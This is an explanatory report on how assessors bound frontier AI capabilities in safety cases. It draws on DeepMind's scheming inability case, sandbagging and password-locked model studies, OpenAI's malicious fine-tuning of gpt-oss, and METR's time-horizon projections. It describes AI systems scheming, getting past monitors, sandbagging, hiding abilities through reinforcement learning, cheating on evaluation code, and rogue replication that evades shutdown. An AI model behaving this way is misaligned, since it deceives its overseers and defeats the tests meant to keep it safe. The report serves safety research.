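The harm an attacker can do with a low success rate also depends on whether they can recognize a success. A hacker usually finds out at once whether an attack has worked. A novice who gets 100 different answers to a technical question, only one of them correct, may not know which to use.

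### Starting from the least favorable belief

Assessors usually know something about a model besides its test results. They may know, for example, that its developer left certain material out of its training. Bayesian inference can combine such knowledge with the tests, but it normally requires a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible success rate. Few assessors could justify one. When a model has failed every test, details that someone made up to complete the prior can determine the answer.

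Bishop, Strigini, Zhao and other software reliability specialists have developed an alternative called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. Many priors fit those beliefs, and the calculation uses the one that gives the most pessimistic answer. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues proposed is similarly cautious, because it acts on the highest estimate of harm from any plausible theory.

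The method was designed for software that has to keep working, so its formulas give the probability of avoiding a failure. In a test of dangerous ability, the event to avoid is a success. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive a general formula, which has a simple special case. Let θ be the assessor's belief, before testing, that the model can't do the task at all. If it can, the assessor says nothing about its success rate x. After k failures, the probability that the next m tries all fail is at least

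min over x of [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − x)^(k+m)] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − x)^k]

The worst x lies between the extremes, because a model with a high success rate would probably have succeeded during the tests, and one with a tiny rate would probably keep failing afterwards. With 100 failures, 100 future tries and θ at 50%, the worst rate is about 0.9%, and the formula gives 83%. Other starting beliefs give very different results.

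| Belief before testing that the model can't do the task | Next 100 tries all fail | Next 1,000 all fail | All future tries fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | at least 48% | at least 16% | at least 10% |
| 50% | at least 83% | at least 60% | at least 50% |
| 90% | at least 97% | at least 93% | at least 90% |

In the last column, where people can keep trying forever, the guarantee is no better than the assessor's starting belief. The 100 failures add nothing, because the model's success rate might be too small to have shown up in 100 tries but large enough to matter eventually. A single success in testing would reduce every figure in the table to zero, because it would prove that the model can do the task, and the assessor has said nothing to rule out a success rate close to 100%.

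The worst prior also depends on the question. If an assessor reused the 0.9% rate from the 100-try calculation for 1,000 tries, the answer would be 71% instead of 60%. Zhao and colleagues warn about this mistake, which always makes the result too optimistic.

A language model samples its words partly at random and can produce almost any text with some tiny probability, so a success rate of exactly zero is hard to defend. Assessors can instead state their belief that the rate is below some very low level. Zhao and colleagues do this for driverless cars, calculating how many miles a type of car must drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no deadlier than human drivers. The standard calculation gives 275 million miles. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million, but one who starts out 10% sure needs 476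 million.

They also consider what happens when the manufacturer replaces the car's software after those 69 million miles. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is at least as safe, it needs another 19 million miles. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs 170 million, more than the original version did. AI developers face a harder version of this problem, because they build new models to be more capable. An assessor would rarely have grounds to be 99% sure that a new model was no better at a dangerous task.

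All these calculations assume that the tries are independent. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Salako and Zhao showing that even a small correlation can have a significant effect. A hundred tries from the same prompt may all fail for the same reason, and a different prompt might avoid that problem.

The starting belief therefore needs good evidence. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticize AI safety cases for neglecting evidence from earlier in development. They say that Clymer and colleagues, and much later work, treat a system as safe because its developer found no problems when it was ready to deploy. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that testing is only one part of the case. For AI, they mention changes in training that limit a model's knowledge of weapons.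 Such changes would give an assessor a reason to doubt the model's ability before testing began, but nobody has a long record of similar models from which to decide whether that doubt should be 50% or 90%.

### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an inability argument about a real model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. The argument has two premises:

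- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning some understanding of what it is and how people are using it.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

The evidence for the second premise came from five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The stealth tests covered skills such as hiding traces and getting past a monitor. In the awareness tests, the model usually had to notice and remove an obstacle in its own computing environment. Gemini did poorly overall, and Phuong and colleagues concluded that it was "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm through scheming.

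Six outside reviewers, led by Stephen Barrett, spent about four person-months examining the argument. They describe their findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). For each claim, they asked whether the test results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They then graded the results on a scale from strong confirmation, through moderate and weak, to evidence against the claim.

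| Claim | Support from the stealth tests | Support from the awareness tests |
|---|---|---|
| The tests measure the ability that matters | moderate | weak |
| Gemini did badly on the tests | moderate | moderate |
| Gemini lacks the ability in real use | weak | weak |

The awareness tests received low marks partly because they were so similar. In nine of the eleven, the model had to realize that it couldn't finish its task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers count the eleven as only about three distinct tests, which makes the failures much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability. If a model with the ability would still fail any one test half the time, it would fail all eleven of a set of unrelated tests once in 2,048 attempts, but it would fail all three of a smaller set once in eight.

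A model that understood its situation could also fail these tests for other reasons, such as giving up too soon or using tools badly. The reviewers thought only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support. In one of the others, which measured influence over people more than stealth, models swayed human decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time.

The tests mostly examined the model by itself in a single session. In real use, it might have tools, a memory that lasts between sessions, and instructions that tell it where it is running. It could then learn from its surroundings what it had failed to work out during the tests. The reviewers described a deployed system as having eleven parts, including the people who oversee it, and found that the tests covered only the language model. The deployed system might be more capable than the one tested, so the tests can't give an upper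 bound on what it could do.

The reviewers add that safety engineers often require failure rates of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm, and that testing alone has never been enough to demonstrate such a rate. By the calculation above, doing so would take about three billion failed attempts.

### Does severe harm need great stealth?

Even perfect tests would not establish that severe harm requires these abilities. Phuong and colleagues reasoned that ordinary oversight has kept all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as those employees. Their diagram of the argument cites "threat modelling and examples" for this premise, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning.

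The reviewers looked for cases in which people had caused severe harm under normal oversight. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after it installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes. Nobody was hiding anything in either case, but a harmful change got past the ordinary checks and took effect before anyone could stop it.

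The reviewers define severe harm as at least $1 billion in losses, which the CrowdStrike outage caused and the Knight Capital failure did not. Both were accidents, whereas DeepMind's argument was about scheming. An accidental fault can be easier to miss than a deliberate one because there is no plan to discover. Still, the CrowdStrike outage is a good reason to doubt that harm on this scale requires the stealth of the most skilled humans. A model trying to cause such an outage would have to make one harmful change look like an honest mistake, and it wouldn't matter if investigators discovered the truth a day later. A model could therefore be dangerous with less stealth than DeepMind assumed it would need.

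The review lists 20 objections and marks ten of them as already raised by Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind. For instance, they acknowledged that a model might act too fast for its overseers, have more chances to cause harm than a person, or receive weaker oversight because close checking costs money. They also warned that their tests might be too hard or too specific, that poor prompting or the model failing on purpose could have lowered the scores, and that they had few human results for comparison.

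The reviewers call the case unusually explicit about its reasoning and weaknesses. To counter the bias of people defending their own work, they approached it as if trying to show that the system was not safe to deploy. But their main counterarguments claim only that the case doesn't justify its conclusion, not that severe harm will occur. They held the case to the standard for a deployment decision, though they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one or had published it only as research. As research, the case made its assumptions clear enough for outsiders to attack, but to justify deployment it would have needed to answer the objections it listed.

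### Adding up the doubts

A safety case can fail even when each of its claims is probably true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines one part of the hacking template, the claim that a developer could detect a new kind of attack and take its model offline within seven days. The claim depends on seven judgments. Three are about the evidence that the developer will detect the attack, revise the safety case and shut the model down in time. The other four are about whether the reasoning from that evidence to the claim is correct.

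If the seven judgments are independent, the probability that all are right is the product of their probabilities. For 95% confidence overall, each must be about 99.3% certain, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could be that sure about, for example, how quickly a company will notice an attack that nobody has seen before. When they tried less demanding figures, including 60% for detecting the attack within a day, the product was only 20%.

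Barrett and colleagues also added up the doubts. If each of seven claims has a 1% chance of being wrong, confidence that all seven are right is at least 93%. They list independence as an assumption of both methods, but the sum is valid without it, because the chance that at least one claim is wrong cannot exceed the total of the separate chances. This makes the sum the safer method for a conservative assessment. A full safety case has many more than seven parts, though, and with 30 parts at 99% each, the sum guarantees only 70% confidence.

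Both methods penalize a developer for being thorough, since every extra claim adds some doubt. A short case with one vague claim may score higher than a detailed one only because nobody has looked for its doubtful points. Barrett and colleagues describe adjustments that raise the result for a more detailed case, but warn that these are subjective.

DeepMind's argument holds if the model lacks either of the two abilities, so it seems to have two separate lines of support, which can raise confidence. If an assessor is 80% sure that the model lacks stealth and 80% sure that it lacks situational awareness, and the two doubts are independent, the chance that it has both is only 4%. The reviewers would rather see evidence that both are missing, partly because the model's surroundings might supply the one it lacks.

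The two doubts are also connected, because both sets of results would be misleading if the model recognized the tests and deliberately failed them. If the chance of this were 10%, there would be a 10% chance that neither set of failures was evidence of inability. The 4% figure leaves this out.

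## How far tests understate ability, and fine-tuning for the worst case

A test can understate a model's ability even when the model is doing its best. The score depends on elicitation, which is the testers' choice of prompt, tools, number of attempts and any extra training. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that tests can give lower bounds on a model's abilities but not upper bounds, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have found the best setup.

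Their example concerns buffer overflows, software flaws in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for its data. In one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of these flaws. With better scaffolding from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly. A limit set at ten times the original score, or 50%, would still have been too low.

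In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) proves a version of this objection by comparing which inputs a model and its tester can tell apart. A person with normal color vision can pass as color-blind, but a color-blind person who has to sort red cards from green ones will soon make a mistake. Similarly, a model that can tell apart more inputs than its tester can answer as if it couldn't, but a model that can tell apart fewer will be caught pretending otherwise if the tester tries the right pair of inputs. Mahran concludes that a safety case based only on a model's behavior has to assume that the model cooperates. The proof shows that such a disguise is possible, but it doesn't show that any actual model could work it out.

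Assessors could live with the objection if better elicitation only ever raised scores a little. They could add a small allowance and carry on.

### The size of the gap in 2025 and 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured how much test results depend on the number of tokens a model may use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives results for hacking tasks as time horizons, here the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. The best models' time horizon rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million.

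A token limit has this effect because longer tasks take more tokens. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a job that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. A fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. One of AISI's simulated attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

The gap is not always this large. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI explains that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, such as by running code. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that often used up its tokens on a hacking benchmark but gained almost nothing from a much larger budget.

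AISI treats a model's score as a lower bound if it is still rising when the test stops. A score that has leveled off is harder to interpret. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that the test's own limits on time or number of steps, rather than the model, may have caused the plateau.

The software around the model can matter as much as the budget. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on a set of puzzle games without instructions when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote for itself. It scored 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and that run cost less.

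Losses from weak test settings also compound. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) calculate that if nine separate settings each let a model show 90% of its ability, the test captures only 39% of it. This assumes the losses are independent, which they admit is a simplification, because a strength in one setting can make up for a weakness in another. They also examined thousands of academic papers that tested language models. The typical paper used models that trailed the best available at the time by about 1.3 times the gap between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Yet about half of the papers' abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. An assessor who collected evidence of inability from such papers would be relying on old models in weak setups.

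### Giving testers more power than users

The main reply to the lower-bound objection is that assessors don't need to know the most a model could ever do. For misuse, they only need a limit on what users will get out of it. If testers can try every setup that a user could, and more, then no user can beat the testers' best result:

highest score any user can reach ≤ highest score the testers can reach

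This is the containment condition R ⊆ M applied to ways of using the model. Barnett and Thiergart accept the reply in principle. The developer of a closed model can give testers a version that never refuses and let them fine-tune it, and ordinary users can do neither. But this advantage disappears if someone steals the weights, so the safety case also depends on the company's security. Government hackers may have better specialists than the testers, and outsiders can't judge how much better because the information is classified. The reply also doesn't cover a model that acts on its own, since it might use its abilities in ways that no human tester discovered.

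Testers can't try every setup, so they build the strongest one they can and assume that weaker ones would do no better. This assumption sometimes fails, because more elicitation can lower the measured ability. In ARC Prize's standard setup, Astra scored 35.2% with its reasoning turned off, 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. A tester who tried only the first two settings and reported the result from the more elaborate one would have reported about half of what the model scored with reasoning off.

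Testers can avoid this by reporting the highest score from any setup they tried. Trying another setup can never lower that figure. If random variation inflates it, the error is on the cautious side because it overstates the system's ability. The figure may still be too low, since a setup nobody tried might score higher.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so attackers have the same access as testers, and the testers' advantage has to come from skill, money and effort. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI trained private copies to be as dangerous as possible. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who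 could retrain the model but not build one like it from scratch.

They used reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to almost zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version on biology, with a web browser, and another on practice hacking exercises. They did not release either version.

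The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" level of danger. A model reaches that level for biology if it gives novices meaningful help creating known biological threats.

| Area | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | one point better on one of OpenAI's four tests, worse on the other three; about equal on outside tests | still below human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures |
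| Hacking | no better on any test | no model completed a simulated network attack without hints |

Fine-tuning made the biggest difference where the released model refused to answer. On one biology test, the released model scored zero because it refused, while the fine-tuned copy beat the human experts. In hacking, the released model never refused, and training raised its scores only slightly. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues tried several other methods, including training on successful examples from a stronger model, but none added more than four percentage points.

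They also compared gpt-oss with existing open models and found that it might add slightly to the danger in biology. This comparison errs toward caution, because they fine-tuned only their own model and so probably understated what the others could do. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach the High level even after fine-tuning, and OpenAI released it.

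### Why the result is an estimate

The study is much better evidence than a test of the released model alone. But it shows how far one team got, and Wallace and colleagues list reasons why another might get further. Their training data was fairly small and left out some skills. The hacking data, for instance, contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The team used basic tools, although other researchers had done better with teams of agents that divide up the work. An attacker could also train the model on the kind of material OpenAI had removed from its original training data.

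The result also depends on how many times an attacker can try. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking exercises. An attacker searching a private copy of software for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay hidden on a live system probably couldn't.

METR (2025), a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, reviewed the study's methods before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine, while METR's table lists eight as adopted. OpenAI had limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. The review did not cover attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the new weights for others to build on.

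METR also asked OpenAI what score would count as High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds internally but did not share them, so outsiders can't tell how far below the threshold the model was. The gap may have been small, since METR describes o3 as close to High, and o3 had already beaten the human experts on three of four biology tests.

To turn this estimate into a bound, OpenAI would have had to show that no attacker within its assumptions could do better, even with methods invented after the release.

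### Recovering abilities that researchers have hidden

Fine-tuning might also defeat sandbagging, since a model hiding an ability may stop hiding it when trained to do the task. To test this, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues made such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) by training them to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The researchers used the password to measure each model's full ability, then tried to recover that ability without the password.

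On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving math problems, training on a single correct example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. But when the examples came from a weaker model, the locked model often stayed far below its full ability, however many examples it received. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, in which the company trained the model on examples from an earlier version of Claude.

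Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the model's own answers, not examples. It often worked, but it can strengthen only what the model tries. When the locked model imitated a model that was very bad at math, it produced so few correct answers that there was almost nothing to reward. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained some models that kept their abilities hidden throughout reinforcement learning, though training on correct examples soon restored those abilities.

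Researchers trained these locked models to follow a simple rule. A model that hid an ability for reasons of its own might be harder to unlock. In a small experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterward.

### Finding the sandbaggers

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports on an exercise led by AISI in which one team built five models and another had to work out which were sandbagging. Two models, Cedar and Oak, had hidden abilities. The other three were honest, but the builders had given two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the investigators.

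The investigators first spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and looking for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. They then had another 80 hours in which they could also train the models. The table gives their confidence that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | hides many abilities | 25% | 96% |
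| Oak | hides only its hacking ability | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | honest | 95% | 95% |

The investigators were right about one model in the first round and two in the second. After the first round they had recommended Cedar as the only model fit to deploy, but its builders had trained it to copy a weaker model so closely that its mistakes looked natural. Yew really was a weak model, with extra layers that only made it look larger. The investigators expected more from a model that size and mistook its failures for sandbagging.

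Training on a single correct example revealed that Cedar was hiding ability. The investigators ran out of time to train Oak this way on hacking, but a later check showed that doing so would have raised its score by 35 percentage points. Oak had been hiding only 13 points, so the size of the increase doesn't show how much a model was hiding. Honest models sometimes improved too. One of them, Baobab, gained 10 points on a difficult science test, and the investigators continued to suspect it.

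To set an upper bound, though, an assessor needs to know only how high a score can go, not why it rose. Training on a correct example brought out the full hidden ability of both sandbaggers. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training on examples of the test task to remove any sandbagging, even if nobody can tell whether there was any.

Other kinds of training were less useful. Teaching the models not to refuse requests recovered nothing and lowered most of their scores. Training on other tasks unlocked Cedar but not Oak, and Oak's abilities on those tasks had never been hidden. This fits the experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues, in which training on one locked subject usually unlocked the others, but training on a subject outside the locked set did little.

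The exercise involved only one team of investigators, and both sandbaggers came from the same original model, so it can't show how often such methods would succeed in general.

### When nobody has a correct example

An assessor worried about a new kind of cyberattack can't train a model on examples of it, because nobody has any. Barnett and Thiergart argue that fine-tuning therefore can't bring out abilities beyond what people know how to do. Taylor and colleagues add that open-ended work such as research may have no model answers to train on. Even where good examples exist, training a reasoning model on another model's work may disrupt its own reasoning.

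Reinforcement learning is then the best alternative, as long as testers can recognize success. Success is easy to recognize in some tasks, since a hacking attempt on a test machine either works or doesn't. It is much harder to recognize in a long research plan, which might take months to try out. If testers can't judge the results at all, they have to train the model on tasks they can judge and hope the effect carries over, which it didn't with Oak.

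Researchers are looking for methods that need neither a password nor correct examples. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes one that begins by writing the first words of a locked model's answer for it, which recovers part of the hidden ability. Researchers can compare the network's activity with and without those words to look for the components that suppress the ability. Partial recovery shows that the model was hiding some ability, but it doesn't give an upper limit on that ability.

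### Leaving a safety margin

Developers can allow for what their tests miss by acting while a model's measured ability is still well below the dangerous level. Barnett and Thiergart note that early safety policies from Anthropic and Google DeepMind explicitly relied on such a "safety buffer". The buffer has to cover both the abilities testers failed to find and those people will later add to the same model with better tools and training.

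Suppose a harm requires hacking tasks that take a person 40 hours, and a test with a small token budget gives a model a time horizon of 2 hours. The margin looks like a factor of 20. If a larger budget alone would raise the time horizon to 14 hours, as in AISI's tests, the real margin is less than a factor of 3, and better scaffolding could shrink it further. AISI also found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a margin based on last year's models may be too small for this year's.

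A margin also helps only if a warning sign appears before the danger. Barnett and Thiergart point out that both may appear at once, for instance when someone finds a better way to elicit them. If a company had planned to take precautions once GPT-4 Turbo could exploit 20% of buffer overflows, and had considered 60% dangerous, Naptime's scaffolding would have taken the model past both thresholds at once.

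OpenAI can't recall downloaded copies of gpt-oss, so its margin has to cover every method anyone invents while those copies are in use.

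## Bounding the next six months of capability from a trend

A developer's safety margin also has to cover the stronger models it will build next, and testers can't fine-tune a model that doesn't exist yet. In November 2025, METR tried to calculate how capable OpenAI's models could become over the next six months. It reduced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's new programming model, to one number, its time horizon. METR projected that number forward and argued that even a pessimistic projection stayed below the level at which two particular dangers would arise. Automated cars predict the movements of other drivers in a similar way, using each driver's current position and a limit on how fast they can move.

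### Turning test results into hours

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a person takes to do the work. The agent usually works several times faster than a person, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max attempted 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR had paid skilled people to do the same work and timed them. It then fitted a logistic curve, which predicts the agent's chance of success from the time t that a person needs:

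probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because the formula gives one half when t equals h. The parameter β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes and its 80% time horizon was about 30 minutes, which imply a β of roughly 0.8. On that curve, the model has about a 91% chance of completing a ten-minute task, 29% for an eight-hour task and 16% for a 20-hour task.

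The 95% confidence interval for the 50% time horizon was wide, from 75 to 350 minutes, mainly because a different selection of tasks could have given a different result. The previous model, GPT-5, had scored 137 minutes. Different tasks would tend to move both scores in the same direction, so METR could compare the two models more reliably than it could measure either one.

The time a task takes people is only a rough guide to how hard it is for an AI. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

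METR also checked whether its own choices had made the score too low. It found seven faulty tasks, and excluding them raised the time horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR had also marked 14 runs as failures because the model cheated. Counting successful cheating as success gave an estimate of 3 hours 50 minutes. With both changes, the estimate was 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 2 to 17.4 hours.

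### The projection

METR needed a range of plausible growth rates as well as a range of starting points. It got both from a bootstrap, which imitates repeating a study by drawing new data sets at random from the existing one, so that some results appear several times and others not at all. The calculation then had three steps:

1. From each new data set, estimate the model's time horizon h and the number of days D in which the time horizons of OpenAI's models had been doubling.
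2. Start the growth 60 days before the model's release, because OpenAI might already have had something equally capable in-house by then. After n days, the projected time horizon is h × 2^((n + 60)/D).
3. For each future date, take the 97.5th percentile of the projections, the value that only 2.5% of them exceed.

The projection for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. Growth from the central estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes would reach that in about seven months if it doubled every three months. Growth from the top of the interval, 5 hours 50 minutes, would almost reach it in the same time with a doubling every six months. METR's earlier work had found doubling times of seven months over the long run and four months more recently, so the projection was pessimistic but not extreme. With a four-month doubling time, the 60-day head start alone adds about 40%.

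METR believed that most other ways of extrapolating would give figures below 20 hours, so it used 20 hours as its outer bound. The extra room was useful because the interval with both scoring changes already reached 17.4 hours in November, above the figure projected for April.

### Why METR thought the dangers needed more

The first danger was that AI would speed up AI researchers more than tenfold. The second was rogue replication, in which an AI acquires money and computers, runs copies of itself and evades shutdown. METR considered an AI takeover unlikely without at least one of these, though it acknowledged other routes, such as sabotage inside an AI company.

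At a 20-hour time horizon, an agent would still fail half the time on programming tasks that take a person 20 hours. METR expected the 80% time horizon to be about four times shorter, so the agent would also fail fairly often on tasks that take a person a day. The argument about research speed rests partly on the time people spend checking code. If checking and correcting an AI's code takes people more than 10% as long as writing it themselves, the work can't go ten times faster, even if the AI writes instantly. METR thought detailed checking did take that long, at least in some areas, and that agents this unreliable would still need it. The company could loosen this part of the limit by checking less.

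For rogue replication, METR argued that an agent hiding from the police and fraud investigators would have to carry out much more complex operations, and far more reliably. But it gave no number for the time horizon either danger would require. METR calculated the upper bound but set the lower bound by judgment, based on how earlier agents had performed.

Another reason for that judgment was that agents did worse in ordinary work than on tests. Agents that could solve hour-long programming problems had made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine. In early 2025, experienced open-source developers had gained little or nothing from AI agents, even though the agents' time horizons were about an hour. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives later evidence of the same gap. At 80% success, time horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as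 those for real work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those for real work inside Google.

This supports METR's use of the test score as a rough upper bound on everyday usefulness. The support is weaker for dangerous tasks that resemble tests, such as hacking, where success is easy to check.

### What METR took on trust

METR needed some facts that only OpenAI had, so it sent the company a list of questions and assumed the answers were true.

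| What OpenAI told METR | What could go wrong if it was false |
|---|---|
| Nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, and no training had directly pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning | The score could be too low, with no sign of it in the model's reasoning |
| The measured abilities matched what OpenAI expected from the growth in training compute | The model might already have broken the trend |
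| OpenAI knew of no evidence against METR's main results and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically | OpenAI could get much more out of the model than METR had |
| OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety work, and people had some oversight of its security work | The model might have had easy ways to tamper with evidence |
| Confidential information relevant to the 20-hour bound | The outer bound might be too low |

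METR chose the 60-day head start before OpenAI told it anything on the subject, and says the confidential information later supported the 20-hour bound. Outsiders can't check this. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the report before publication. METR says their review didn't change its conclusions, but warns the public not to rely on the arrangement as formal oversight.

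### How the bound fared

In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of tasks, on which GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 3 hours 57 minutes. The bound for April had been about five times the model's original score, so the equivalent on the new scale is about 19 hours 40 minutes. The table gives METR's measurements with the new tasks.

| Model | Developer | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | November 2025 | 3 h 57 min |
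| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | December 2025 | 6 h 34 min |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | February 2026 | 6 h 30 min |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | March 2026 | 5 h 42 min |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | April 2026 | no measurement as of May 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Anthropic | April 2026 | likely at least 16 h |

Every OpenAI model METR had measured by then was well under the bound on both scales. The best, GPT-5.2, scored only 1.7 times as high as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

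The margin is smaller if cheating counts as success. GPT-5.4's time horizon would then be about 13 hours, according to Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news article. METR usually scores cheating as failure, which is reasonable for comparing models but can make an upper bound too low, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to do it honestly.

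By June, this choice determined the result. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its standard setup.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

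METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. They are relevant to the bound because of the 60-day head start. If OpenAI had a model this capable 60 days before METR published its evaluation on June 26, it had one in late April. The standard score is consistent with the bound, but the interval is too wide to confirm it.

Anthropic's models came closer to the bound, though they don't test it directly because METR had calculated it from OpenAI's growth rate. Treating it as a limit for the whole industry would mean comparing Claude Mythos Preview with the bound's equivalent on the new scale, about 19 hours 40 minutes. Nobody can say whether the model passed that, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. Even the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has an interval from about 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told the journalist Timothy B. Lee that adding or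 removing a single task might have moved that estimate to 8 or 20 hours (Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

There is also evidence that agents were doing much longer tasks of certain kinds. METR had said that agents would probably still fail some tasks over 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash video game just by interacting with it. In February and March 2026, it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), those agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. In one of the benchmarks, MirrorCode, agents have to recreate complex programs without their source code.

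These successes don't contradict the projection for OpenAI, because they come from four companies and completing some long tasks is not the same as completing half of them. But they show how far a model's ability on one kind of task can exceed its overall time horizon. A safety case has to consider the tasks that the harm involves, which AI may do unusually well.

### Why past growth can't rule out a break

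An engineer can bound a car's acceleration from its engine and tires, but nothing comparable limits how fast a time horizon can grow. A bootstrap resamples past results, so it produces growth rates similar to those already seen, but a new algorithm or an unusually large increase in computing power could bring faster growth. In the three-line argument, M contains only futures in which the old trend continues, so R ⊆ M holds only if the trend doesn't break.

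The 97.5% chance of staying under the bound applies only if the trend holds. METR stated this condition and said it couldn't rule out a break in the trend. It had also been making such projections for only about eight months. If there were a 10% chance of a break, the chance of staying under the bound could be as low as about 88%.

A trend can be hard to extrapolate even when it doesn't break. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra used past growth to estimate that the leading time horizon would be somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year, then raised the forecast to 24 hours in case growth had sped up. By early March, after the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra considered this forecast much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). But it was a middle estimate, whereas METR had deliberately used one near the top of its range.

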